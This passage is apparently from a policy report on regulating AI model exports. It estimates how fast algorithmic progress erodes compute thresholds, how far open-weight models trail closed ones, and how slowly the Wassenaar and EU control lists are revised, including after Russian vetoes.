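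BIS has already used the 0Y521 category for AI. In January 2020 it listed software specially designed to train neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar data, and required a licence for every destination except Canada. It defined that software mainly by function. An entry for advanced models could also define them by function, or it could set a numerical limit. Either way, the entry would be public and apply to every developer. But officials would still have to choose the definition, because the category doesn't supply one.

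BIS does not appear to have taken up the suggestion. Its November 2026 rule covers chips, data centres and chip factories, and none of the main provisions that National Law Review lists controls models. But the rule does give BIS a further power to send "is informed" letters about chips that might go to restricted users of data centres.

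## How fast does algorithmic progress erode a fixed compute threshold?

Officials who control models by name have to act again whenever a developer releases a new one. A compute threshold applies to new models automatically, but the capability it stands for keeps changing, because developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose the training compute needed for some fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year. If it took T₀ operations at the start, then after t years it takes:

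T = T₀ / g^t

Published estimates of g mostly lie between 2 and 60. The table applies four of them to the American limit of 10^26 operations. It covers two years, slightly longer than the 22 months the limit was in the regulations. The costs are based on Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations and are not adjusted for any fall in the price of computing.

| g | Compute needed after two years | Cost | Time for the compute to fall tenfold |
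|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^26 / 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 | $7.8 million | 25 months |
| 6 | 10^26 / 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.9 million | 15 months |
| 16 | 10^26 / 256 ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 | $270,000 | 10 months |
| 60 | 10^26 / 3,600 ≈ 2.8 × 10^22 | $19,000 | 7 months |

If g is 3, a mid-sized company could match the models that the limit originally covered with one-ninth of the compute limit. If g is 60, a university department could match them. Estimates of g differ this much partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers have measured different things.

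### How researchers estimated g

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and from an older collection, Penn Treebank. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which the error falls as the number of parameters N and training tokens D rise, and replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that also grow exponentially with the year of publication. If a newer model predicts text as well as an older one that has twice as many parameters, they attribute the difference to better methods.

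Compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up. If better methods doubled each of them every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. The estimated doubling time is 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g, the factor by which effective compute grows each year, about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

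This estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, later called that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Parker Whitfill had argued that correcting it could make the growth rate up to nine times slower, and Ho described this as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With updated data, the confidence interval for g widened to between 1.5 and 64.

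The figure of 6 rests on benchmarks instead of text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and fitted both on a single scale. This lets them compare two models that never took the same test. They then related capability to training compute:

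capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had used the same methods and data within each generation and changed only the scale. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that wants to keep capability constant can therefore reduce ln(training compute) by 0.297/0.168 each year, which gives:

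g = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Since k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small error in k changes g greatly. The first two Llama generations gave g values of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gave 20, and nobody could explain the difference. Each estimate used only four models. With statistical uncertainty included, g ranges from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The figures of 16 and 60 come from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a simpler method. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an index that averages ten benchmarks. For scores on this index from 5 upwards, in steps of 5, Scher listed the models that had reached each score with less training compute than any earlier model. He then drew a line through the models for each score to measure how fast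 the compute requirement fell between 2023 and 2025. The median of these lines gives a g of 16. An average that gives more weight to the lines he trusted most gives 57, which he rounds to 60.

The higher figure depends heavily on the line for a score of 45, where the compute requirement appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took a great deal of compute, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not become ten times better in that week. When he removed Grok 3 and one other large model, the weighted figure fell only to 44, because the line stayed steep without them. Leaving out the score of 45 would reduce it to about 25 but barely move the median, so the median of 16 is the better summary of his data.

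Scher's own estimate, taking other research into account, is about 20, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 200. Ho's best guess in the Epoch review is 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Both ranges are too wide for a regulator to use in setting a reliable schedule of threshold reductions.

### Reaching a capability first and copying it later

Scher's figures are higher partly because they describe catch-up, which is how quickly developers learn to reproduce a capability that somebody has already reached. Progress at the frontier is how much improved methods help the leading developer reach something new. Nobody can measure this directly, because it depends on what older methods would have achieved with more compute than anyone gave them.

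Catching up is usually easier than leading, because followers know that the goal is possible, may have read how the leader reached it, and can use distillation. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and took only 3% of the compute. Scher counts such gains as progress, while Ho and colleagues (2025) leave out models they knew to be distilled.

Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, a pace that would give a g of about 40. But Alibaba trained it partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, which a developer without such models could not have done.

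Both speeds matter for a legal limit, the frontier's until a model first reaches a dangerous capability and the followers' after that. Suppose a capability that no model has yet would take 10^26 operations today. If methods at the frontier improve threefold a year, the leading developer could reach it after one year with 3.3 × 10^25 operations. If followers then improve 16-fold in the next year, they need only 2.1 × 10^24. A government that had assumed a steady factor of 3 would have expected them to need 1.1 × 10^25, about five times as much.

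The rate of erosion also depends on which training compute is counted. The European Commission's rules leave out the larger model's training, so the whole reduction in compute from distillation appears as a higher g. The clause on generated data in the former American entry would have slowed the apparent erosion in some cases.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All the estimates so far treat g as the same for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. They removed modern improvements one at a time and measured how much extra compute training needed to reach the same result. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, far less than the product of the individual savings, 21.7.

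The exception was the change of architecture from the LSTM, which processes text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage kept growing with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated that it would reach 352-fold at 2023 compute budgets.

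The estimate also includes a factor of 3.7 from balancing parameters and data better, and 2.6 from the remaining improvements. The total saving from 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For models trained with only 10^16 operations, the saving over the same period might be 20-fold. On this account, much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of inventions comes from two old ones, whose benefit grows as developers scale up.

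The result also shows that g depends on the starting point used for comparison. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models gains about 63% in efficiency every year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold, which means zero annual progress by that measure. A limit written in 2025 starts from the methods of 2025, so an estimate measured against the methods of 2012 could overstate how quickly the limit will erode.

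The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the researchers had to extrapolate by several powers of ten. They did not test better training data either. Patel and Han (2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining old and new model designs with old and new data, again at small scale. They attribute most of the improvement since 2019 to the data, but caution against concluding that the work on models mattered little. This weakens a fixed compute threshold, because a small developer can download a better data set and benefit at once, but gains much less from an architecture that helps only at large scale.

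*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop raising capability unless compute also grows. Every capability then has a minimum compute requirement that no algorithm can reduce, so a threshold at or below that minimum would cover every model with the capability. But the paper also suggests that developers short of compute might find algorithms suited to small training runs. Export controls on chips give Chinese developers a strong reason to look for them.

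### Newer estimates

More recent estimates still vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) favours a figure near the low end. It notes that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months, almost the same rate as for text prediction. The cost of running a model of given quality also fell at a similar rate, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

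That agreement may be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known figures of 3 to 4 a year describe different things. Two concern training, and the third concerns the cost of running models, which has fallen mainly because of distillation. For a government that needs g for training compute, a similar number for something else is weak evidence.

Two studies of many models suggest that erosion varies by skill and by level. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores developers could achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute. They then checked whether later models exceeded those limits. The limits held up well on four of six tests but kept rising in mathematics.

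If g were 16 for every skill, many more of the later models should have exceeded the old limits. The study counts only pre-training compute, so if developers had moved more of their effort into later training, the limits should have looked even less stable. A threshold might therefore hold for years for some skills but erode quickly for skills, such as attacking software, that developers can improve with checkable problems.

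*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold over the whole period studied. Even if that had taken two years, g would be under 3. The compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000 times, a figure that also includes the effects of individual developers' own methods and unusually efficient single models. Export officials should worry more about this second figure, because a foreign buyer needs only one efficient model.

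### Lower the limit or raise it?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect gives everyone better performance for the same money, including the companies that spend most, so these companies usually still reach new capabilities first.

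Suppose three developers' budgets stay at 2 × 10^26, 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 operations, and a capability takes 10^26 operations at the start. With a g of 3, the largest developer has the capability immediately, the middle one gets it after about a year and a half, and the smallest after about three and a half years. Throughout this period, a threshold fixed at 10^26 covers only the largest developer. By the time the smallest developer has the capability, the largest has moved well beyond it, because its budget now achieves what 10^28 operations would have achieved at the start.

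Whether that is a failure depends on what the control is for. The limit still covers the right developer if officials are worried about the newest and most powerful models. But if they are worried about one particular capability, such as help with a known pathogen, the limit misses two of the three sources, and an attacker may not need a better model. The access effect is the more serious problem for control lists because they mostly deal with particular dangers.

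To keep covering the same capability, a government has to divide the limit every year by g, the factor by which algorithmic progress reduces the compute that capability requires. But a government that wants to keep licensing only a handful of models has to multiply the limit by about five every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year and that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. If all developers' compute budgets grow at that rate, a company with a fifth of the leader's budget passes any fixed limit one year after the leader, and a company with a twenty-fifth passes it two years after.

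| Aim | Limit today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep covering the same capability, if g is 3 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Keep covering the same capability, if g is 6 | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Keep the same distance from the largest training runs | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

After two years, the two aims require limits that differ by a factor of 225 if g is 3, and 900 if g is 6. Keeping the limit at 10^26 would not be a useful compromise, because it would cover a growing number of large models, some of them no better than what anyone can download, and miss efficient models with the capability that originally worried officials.

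Foreign availability adds to the pressure to raise the threshold, as it did with computers. Officials who instead set the threshold by how dangerous models are will lower it until it covers models that are already on public websites.

Lowering the limit also works only up to a point. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based controls would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. A good card that achieves 6 × 10^13 operations a second would perform about 2 × 10^21 in a year, which is 1/50,000 of 10^26. Compute requirements would fall by that factor in about ten years if g stayed at 3, six years if it stayed at 6 and under three years if it stayed at 60. Nobody knows whether any of these rates will last that long.

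The upward pressure from growth in training compute may also weaken. Ho wrote in his Epoch review that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with fivefold growth. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest efficiency gains need ever larger training runs, slower growth in compute would also reduce g, and a fixed limit would last longer in both respects. If most of the gains come from better data instead, g could stay high.

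### How far open-weight models lag behind

The strength of the upward pressure depends on how soon open-weight models match closed ones. Epoch AI measures this with an index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* reports a separate result for cybersecurity. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), published on a personal website, makes a similar comparison with the Artificial Analysis index. The American and British government testing bodies, CAISI and AISI, have also published assessments.

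| Open-weight model | Measure | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| Best available since January 2026, on average | Epoch AI's general index | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | About 8 months |

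Some of the variation comes from comparing different models. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 come from different companies, and a developer that releases models infrequently will look further behind just before a release than just after it. Epoch's average smooths this out. An earlier version of the calculation gave three months, so the average also changes as new models appear.

But estimates of the lag for GLM-5.2 alone range from 3.4 to 7 months, so the choice of test must matter too. Open-weight developers seem to be closer to the frontier in general knowledge and reasoning than in cybersecurity. They may also prepare their models for well-known public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four months gives about eight, the same as CAISI's figure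 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though that may be a coincidence. Private tests may also overstate the gap, because testers who want to protect their questions often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores.

The figures also describe the past. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, the same as GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how old the matching closed model was, but it does not show that an open-weight model will reach 60 in another 3.4 months.

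### How long a control stays useful

If these lags continue, a licence requirement for a new closed model denies foreign buyers its general capabilities for about four to eight months. After that, they can download a similar open-weight model. For cyber capabilities, the delay is probably closer to eight months. The delay could lengthen if the few companies, most of them Chinese, that publish the best open-weight models kept their weights private.

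A standing rule applies to each new model from the start, so it can cover the whole period before an equivalent model becomes available to everyone. A government that has to write a new rule or change a limit loses part of that period. The American rule of January 2025 gave exporters four months to prepare. If a rule for a specific new capability followed the same timetable, it would begin to apply just as the period ended, based on Epoch's average.

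A delay of a few months can still be useful. Pilz and colleagues argue that governments and leading developers should use the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to prepare defences. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer can help other companies find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers have a comparable model. Delay is less useful in biology, where a model that helps design a harmful agent may be of little help in finding a treatment.

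The short lag creates a further difficulty for a compute limit. Suppose officials want to control only closed models that are better than the best open-weight one. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Over a four-month lag, it grows by a factor of 15^(4/12) ≈ 2.5, and over an eight-month lag, by 15^(8/12) ≈ 6. The models that officials want to control therefore have about 2.5 to 6 times the effective compute of the best open-weight model.

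Differences in efficiency between developers can be much larger, up to 61-fold according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* A threshold set exactly between the best open-weight model and the best closed one could therefore misclassify some models even on the day it took effect.

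## Can lists revised once a year by consensus keep pace?

A compute threshold that may misclassify some models on the day it takes effect will need frequent correction. The Wassenaar Arrangement changes its lists once a year, and only if all 42 members consent. A government's first proposal takes about 22 months to become a binding rule in the EU, and roughly half of that time passes after the members have agreed.

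### From a proposal to the December plenary

Only member governments can propose a change, though the idea often comes from a company that is losing sales to foreign rivals or a licensing officer who keeps having to explain an ambiguous entry. *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) describes the process as it stood around 2012, including the thirteen-section form that the sponsoring government fills in. The sponsor provides the current and proposed wording, a technical justification and a proposed review date, and answers questions based on the selection criteria, including one on foreign availability.

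Expertise France's *Updating the control lists*, training material from the French government's agency for technical cooperation, gives a newer calendar. Members submit proposals at the start of the year, and their technical experts meet in April, June and September. The experts vote informally in June and hold a binding vote in September. A policy group then considers the agreed list, and the plenary, the annual meeting of all members, approves it in December. Members make around 100 proposals a year, many of them only clarifications or editorial changes.

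Much of the work happens between the sessions, when smaller groups look for wording and a number that every government can accept. A proposal that fails can come back the next year. According to *Revising Export Control Lists*, an unspoken rule required the sponsor to withdraw and rewrite a proposal after three years.

### Eleven more months to become law

Some countries apply the Wassenaar lists directly, so a change takes effect there at once, but most have to rewrite their own law first. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) summarises the decisions of the plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) records that these decisions entered EU law on 20 November 2026, the day after publication and about eleven and a half months after the plenary.

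The two cycles before it took almost exactly as long. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the dates of the earlier updates.

| Wassenaar plenary | Commission adopts the new EU list | Publication | Months from plenary to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2023 | 5 September 2024 | 7 November 2024 | 11.3 |
| 4–5 December 2024 | 8 September 2025 | 14 November 2025 | 11.3 |
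| 3–4 December 2025 | 14 September 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 11.5 |

The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object, which accounts for the gap between adoption and publication. Drafting, consulting national experts and translating the text into 24 languages take the other nine months. This is still faster than before. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that changes the regimes made during 2010 reached EU law only in April 2012.

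The United States implements Wassenaar decisions on a less regular schedule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) appeared about five and a half months after the plenary. *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) appeared ten and a half months after the decisions of December 2022. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) appeared 21 months after the decisions of December 2018, although the Bureau had implemented a few of the 2018 additions, on emerging technologies, in May 2019.

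So a government that cares about a particular entry can bring it forward. The Commission can also act quickly. On 3 May 2022 it adopted an act removing Russia from the EU's general export authorisations, which are standing permissions for certain destinations, and published it the next day. That act was much easier to draft because it concerned a destination rather than the definition of an item. But most of the eleven months is due to administrative habit and staffing, and governments could shorten it without changing anything at Wassenaar.

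### What the delay does to a compute limit

Suppose the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the low end of the estimates applied to the American limit in the previous section. Over eleven and a half months, it would fall by a factor of 2.9, or 5.6 if the annual factor is 6. A limit that was exactly right at the December plenary would therefore be about three to six times too high when EU exporters first had to obey it.

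But the number is older than that, because the sponsor had to include one in its proposal. The table tracks a capability that takes 10^26 operations in mid-January, when a government submits its text, on the assumption that the number doesn't change during the negotiations.

| Point in the cycle | Months after the proposal | Compute needed, annual factor of 3 | Compute needed, annual factor of 6 |
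|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Plenary | 10.5 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Entry into EU law | 22 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Next annual update of EU law | 34 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^23 |

The last row matters because the entry has to work for a year after it takes effect. By the end of that year, a developer could reach the capability with 1/22 to 1/160 of the legal compute limit.

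The experts can revise the limit up to September, and they can set it to allow for expected progress. *Revising Export Control Lists* describes them doing this for computers in the 1990s. A change then took around two years to get from proposal to national law, during which performance was likely to double, and officials "had to play a guessing game" about how far to raise the limit. A wrong guess mattered little, because a doubling that came six months early or late changed the right limit by perhaps 20 or 30 per cent.

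The same guess is far harder for model weights. If officials assume an annual factor of 3 when the true factor is 6, they will set a limit that is 3.6 times too high when it takes effect. Anson Ho's 80% range for the annual factor, 2 to 50, implies a fall of between 3.6-fold and 1,300-fold over 22 months. A government that wants to license only the largest training runs would instead need a limit 19 times higher after 22 months.

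Foreign availability changes in the same period. If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind closed ones, an open-weight model as good as the best closed model at the time of the proposal would have been on public websites for over a year before the EU rule applied. The sponsor's answer on foreign availability could have been accurate when it was written but out of date by the time the rule applied.

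### What Russia has blocked

All of this assumes that the members agree. They often have not since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and a faster procedure would not help them agree.

The members negotiate in private, so the public evidence comes mainly from governments and specialists who describe the results. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Russia blocked consensus on several additions to the list. The European Commission's memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) describes the regimes' changes in 2024 as "restricted in number" and attributes this to Russia's behaviour. The missing items seem to have been mostly emerging technologies, including quantum computers and some semiconductor equipment, since like-minded governments later controlled these on their own.

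Helder (2025), in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, goes further and writes that Russia has "consistently vetoed additions" since the invasion, but the record does not quite support that. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) lists new controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, and updated controls on high-performance computers. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) lists new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making the metal powders used in high-end 3D printing. Russia was a member throughout, so it must have let these pass.

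The 2025 statement has less substance. The members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed survey equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The chair mentions no new controls.

Many of the changes the regimes agreed on in 2025 loosened the lists. According to National Law Review (2026), the regime decisions that reached the EU list in November 2026 raised the power limit for one class of industrial laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts and the limit for rechargeable battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. Members can easily agree to raise a limit to follow the market because every member has exporters who benefit.

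Consensus is awkward for a compute threshold that has to fall every year, because each reduction would be a new restriction that any one member could block. If Russia accepted an entry in its first year and then refused every change, the old number would stay on the list even as better algorithms let models trained below it reach the capabilities it was meant to control.

Members can prevent a refusal from freezing an entry by attaching a validity note, which makes that entry lapse on a set date unless everyone agrees to keep it. A refusal would then remove the entry, which is hardly better for a government that wants the control. Three such notes were active in 2012.

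Groups that decide by consensus can still tighten a threshold when no member objects. The Australia Group, which does not include Russia, used to control machines that can build continuous DNA or RNA chains of more than 1,500 bases, and recently lowered that threshold to 500.

Removing Russia from Wassenaar would be difficult for the same reason as outvoting it. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) summarises an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which reported that in January 2024 American and European officials discussed both expelling Russia and carrying on without it. Russia would not vote for its own removal, and the Center saw no sign that Russia would leave voluntarily, since membership gives it status and a veto.

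Political vetoes also predate this war. *Revising Export Control Lists* mentions several states that blocked every change in a given year to make a point about something else.

### Controls agreed without Russia

Governments responded by adopting the blocked items in parallel under their own laws. The United States did so in September 2024, with the rule that added the quantum entry. According to Helder, the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom introduced national controls in the two years before September 2025.

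This created a legal problem for the EU. The Commission can amend the common list only "in conformity with" obligations and commitments that the member states have accepted, either in the international regimes or by treaty. An item that Russia had vetoed was not on any regime's list, so the Commission seemed unable to add it. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed that the member states confirm to one another, as members of Wassenaar, that they were committed to controlling the item. The Commission would then treat that as the required commitment.

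They confirmed this on 23 May 2025. The Commission then created a separate group of entries, the 500 series, for items that the EU controls without a regime decision. The first batch took effect on 15 November 2025 and covered quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, citing the Financial Times, calls this the first time since the invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus.

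The member states accepted a second batch of commitments on 15 April 2026, which took effect that November. It extended the chip entry to chips designed for data centres with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92. It also added more chipmaking equipment.

The first batch became law just under six months after the member states committed to it, and the second took a little over seven months. That is faster than the eleven months for regime decisions, but the comparison overstates the speed of the 500 series, because the Commission publishes one main update a year, in November, and the commitments came later in that cycle than a December plenary decision would have. The first entries came 22 months after the white paper, coincidentally the length of a full Wassenaar cycle. By then the United States had controlled quantum computers for 14 months.

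The EU list covered Nvidia's A100 chip four years after the American list did, and by then Nvidia had replaced the chip twice. The A100's TPP was too low for the first version of the EU entry, and only the density test in the second version covered it.

The Commission has corrected mistakes in the 500 series more quickly than Wassenaar's members have corrected theirs. In November 2026 it removed the technology for developing and making complete quantum computers, which had been on the list for a year, but kept the machines themselves and the technology for some of their parts. Wassenaar's members took four years to fix their entry on intrusion software.

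The legal basis is plausible but untested. The regulation refers to commitments accepted "as members of" the regimes, and the Commission admits that these commitments have "not yet been added" to Wassenaar's list. Cyprus belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar, so it cannot have accepted any commitment as a Wassenaar member. An exporter who challenged a licence refusal could argue that a promise among 27 governments is not a commitment under a regime that has declined to adopt it. The Commission would presumably answer that Wassenaar's members discussed the items and nearly all supported control.

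The route also needs every EU government to agree. That is consensus among a smaller and friendlier group, but it is still consensus.

EU sanctions ban the sale to Russia of anything on the common dual-use list, with some exceptions, so each item the EU adds to the list after a Russian veto automatically falls under the ban.

### How far the lists diverge

The usual objection to acting outside consensus is that the same product then needs a licence in one country but not in another. Helder raised this objection about the EU's single market in particular, where a company can sometimes choose which member state to export from.

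National lists differ a lot. In July 2026 the Commission published a compilation of the lists that member states keep in addition to the common EU list. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) summarises the three contributions. The Dutch list covers semiconductor equipment. Spain's ranges from ammonium nitrate to quantum computers and surveillance systems. Finland's covers high-performance chips of the kind used for AI, and related computers. EU law allows other member states to require a licence for items on these lists but does not oblige them to, so the compilation helps governments close gaps but does not guarantee that they will.

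Even where two governments control the same thing, their thresholds can differ. The American entry covers every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its purpose. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers with a TPP of about 5,300, therefore needs a licence for export to China under American rules. The new EU band does not cover it because it is not designed for data centres.

There are also signs of convergence. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission revises dual-use list* reports that the 2025 update brought the EU closer to the American position. Mondaq (2026) expects Norway to copy the 2026 update into its own list, as it normally does. Hamamoto's *Wassenaar Arrangement Under Strain* (2026), a guide from a company that sells export-control software, reports that the United Kingdom renumbered its national entries to match the 500 series in December 2025. If like-minded governments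 are slowly aligning their lists, the remaining differences may be tolerable for chips, which come from a handful of companies.

Gaps between countries' controls do more harm when the controlled item is model weights. A developer with offices in two countries can move a file between them in minutes, and one lawful export from the country with looser rules is enough to put the weights beyond control everywhere. Differences in how governments count operations, like those that affected the invented model Alder, would create the same kind of gap.

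### The case for slow consensus

Consensus is slow, but it gives an entry a reach that a national rule cannot easily match. An agreed entry applies in 42 countries, and many others borrow the text. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), who heads Wassenaar's secretariat, calls the lists "not only a global standard but a public good" and mentions regular discussions with 45 non-member countries. He has an interest in defending the institution, but Expertise France also notes that a considerable number of non-members apply the lists in whole or in part. An American entry on weights would not spread that widely by example alone.

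Scrutiny by specialists from many countries also catches mistakes, though not all of them, as the intrusion-software entry shows. *Revising Export Control Lists* quotes guidance to the members that a good specification uses "control parameters known by industry" and avoids definitions that depend on what the buyer will do. The old computer measure, MTOPS, did not meet the first condition because nobody in the industry used it. Companies had to calculate it just to find out whether they needed a licence. Experts who remembered MTOPS would question a secret capability test, or a compute figure that many exporters do not have.

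Annual revision is also predictable. A manufacturer can read the December decisions and has most of a year to reclassify its products before the EU version applies, whereas Anthropic had no such warning in June 2026. AEB advises companies to check all their product data against each update, which is a substantial job for a firm with thousands of parts.

These benefits are largest for items that change slowly. Machine-tool accuracy is worth two years of careful argument because the answer will still be right in ten years. A compute threshold would be out of date by the time it was agreed, and 42 countries would adopt the same outdated number. Definitions of what counts as an operation and rules for running a test could stay useful for years, and disagreement between governments about them would do the most harm.

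### China, and the absence of an entry for weights

China is not a member of Wassenaar, so an agreed entry would leave the exports of the leading open-weight developers largely unaffected, even if all 42 members enforced it perfectly. The United Arab Emirates, where a government institute developed the Falcon models, is not a member either. An entry could still be worthwhile, since the strongest closed models still come from American companies. But China's absence limits what an agreement could achieve, and it would give American and European developers a good argument for keeping any threshold well above the level of the best Chinese release.

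The published outcomes for 2022, 2024 and 2025 mention no entry for AI models or their weights. A member may have proposed one without the public knowing, because proposals circulate on a secure system, working group reports are restricted, and the chair announces only what the members have agreed. The Arrangement's next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, and no news of its outcome had appeared by 4 December.

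The United States would once have been the obvious sponsor, because it had a finished text, but it has since repealed it.

A government would probably have to submit a proposal to Wassenaar even if the plan were to act without Russia, because the EU's legal argument for the 500 series depends on most Wassenaar members having discussed and supported those items. A government that submitted a text on weights in January 2027 could expect a decision that December and an EU rule in about November 2028. If Russia vetoed the text and EU governments confirmed their own commitment the following spring, the rule would arrive in the same November update.

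## How could the measures be combined or made to update themselves?

An outdated compute limit does less harm if exceeding it only triggers a test, or if the limit can change without a new negotiation. Legislators and researchers have proposed four designs to reduce this harm: using compute only to choose which models to test, setting the limit relative to other models, writing future changes into the rule, and regulating the developer instead of the model. Most of the working examples come from AI safety laws, so a government would have to adapt them for export controls.

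### Compute first, then a test

The EU's AI Act has the most developed two-stage test. It places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this group if evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so the compute threshold shifts the burden of proof while capability remains the legal test.

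The developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of crossing the limit, or of learning that a model will cross it, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. It can then contest the presumption, but it must base its case on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

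The Commission can also designate a model below the limit, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. According to Bommasani and colleagues, its criteria in Annex XIII include the parameter count, the size of the data set, the cost and energy use of training, benchmark results, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

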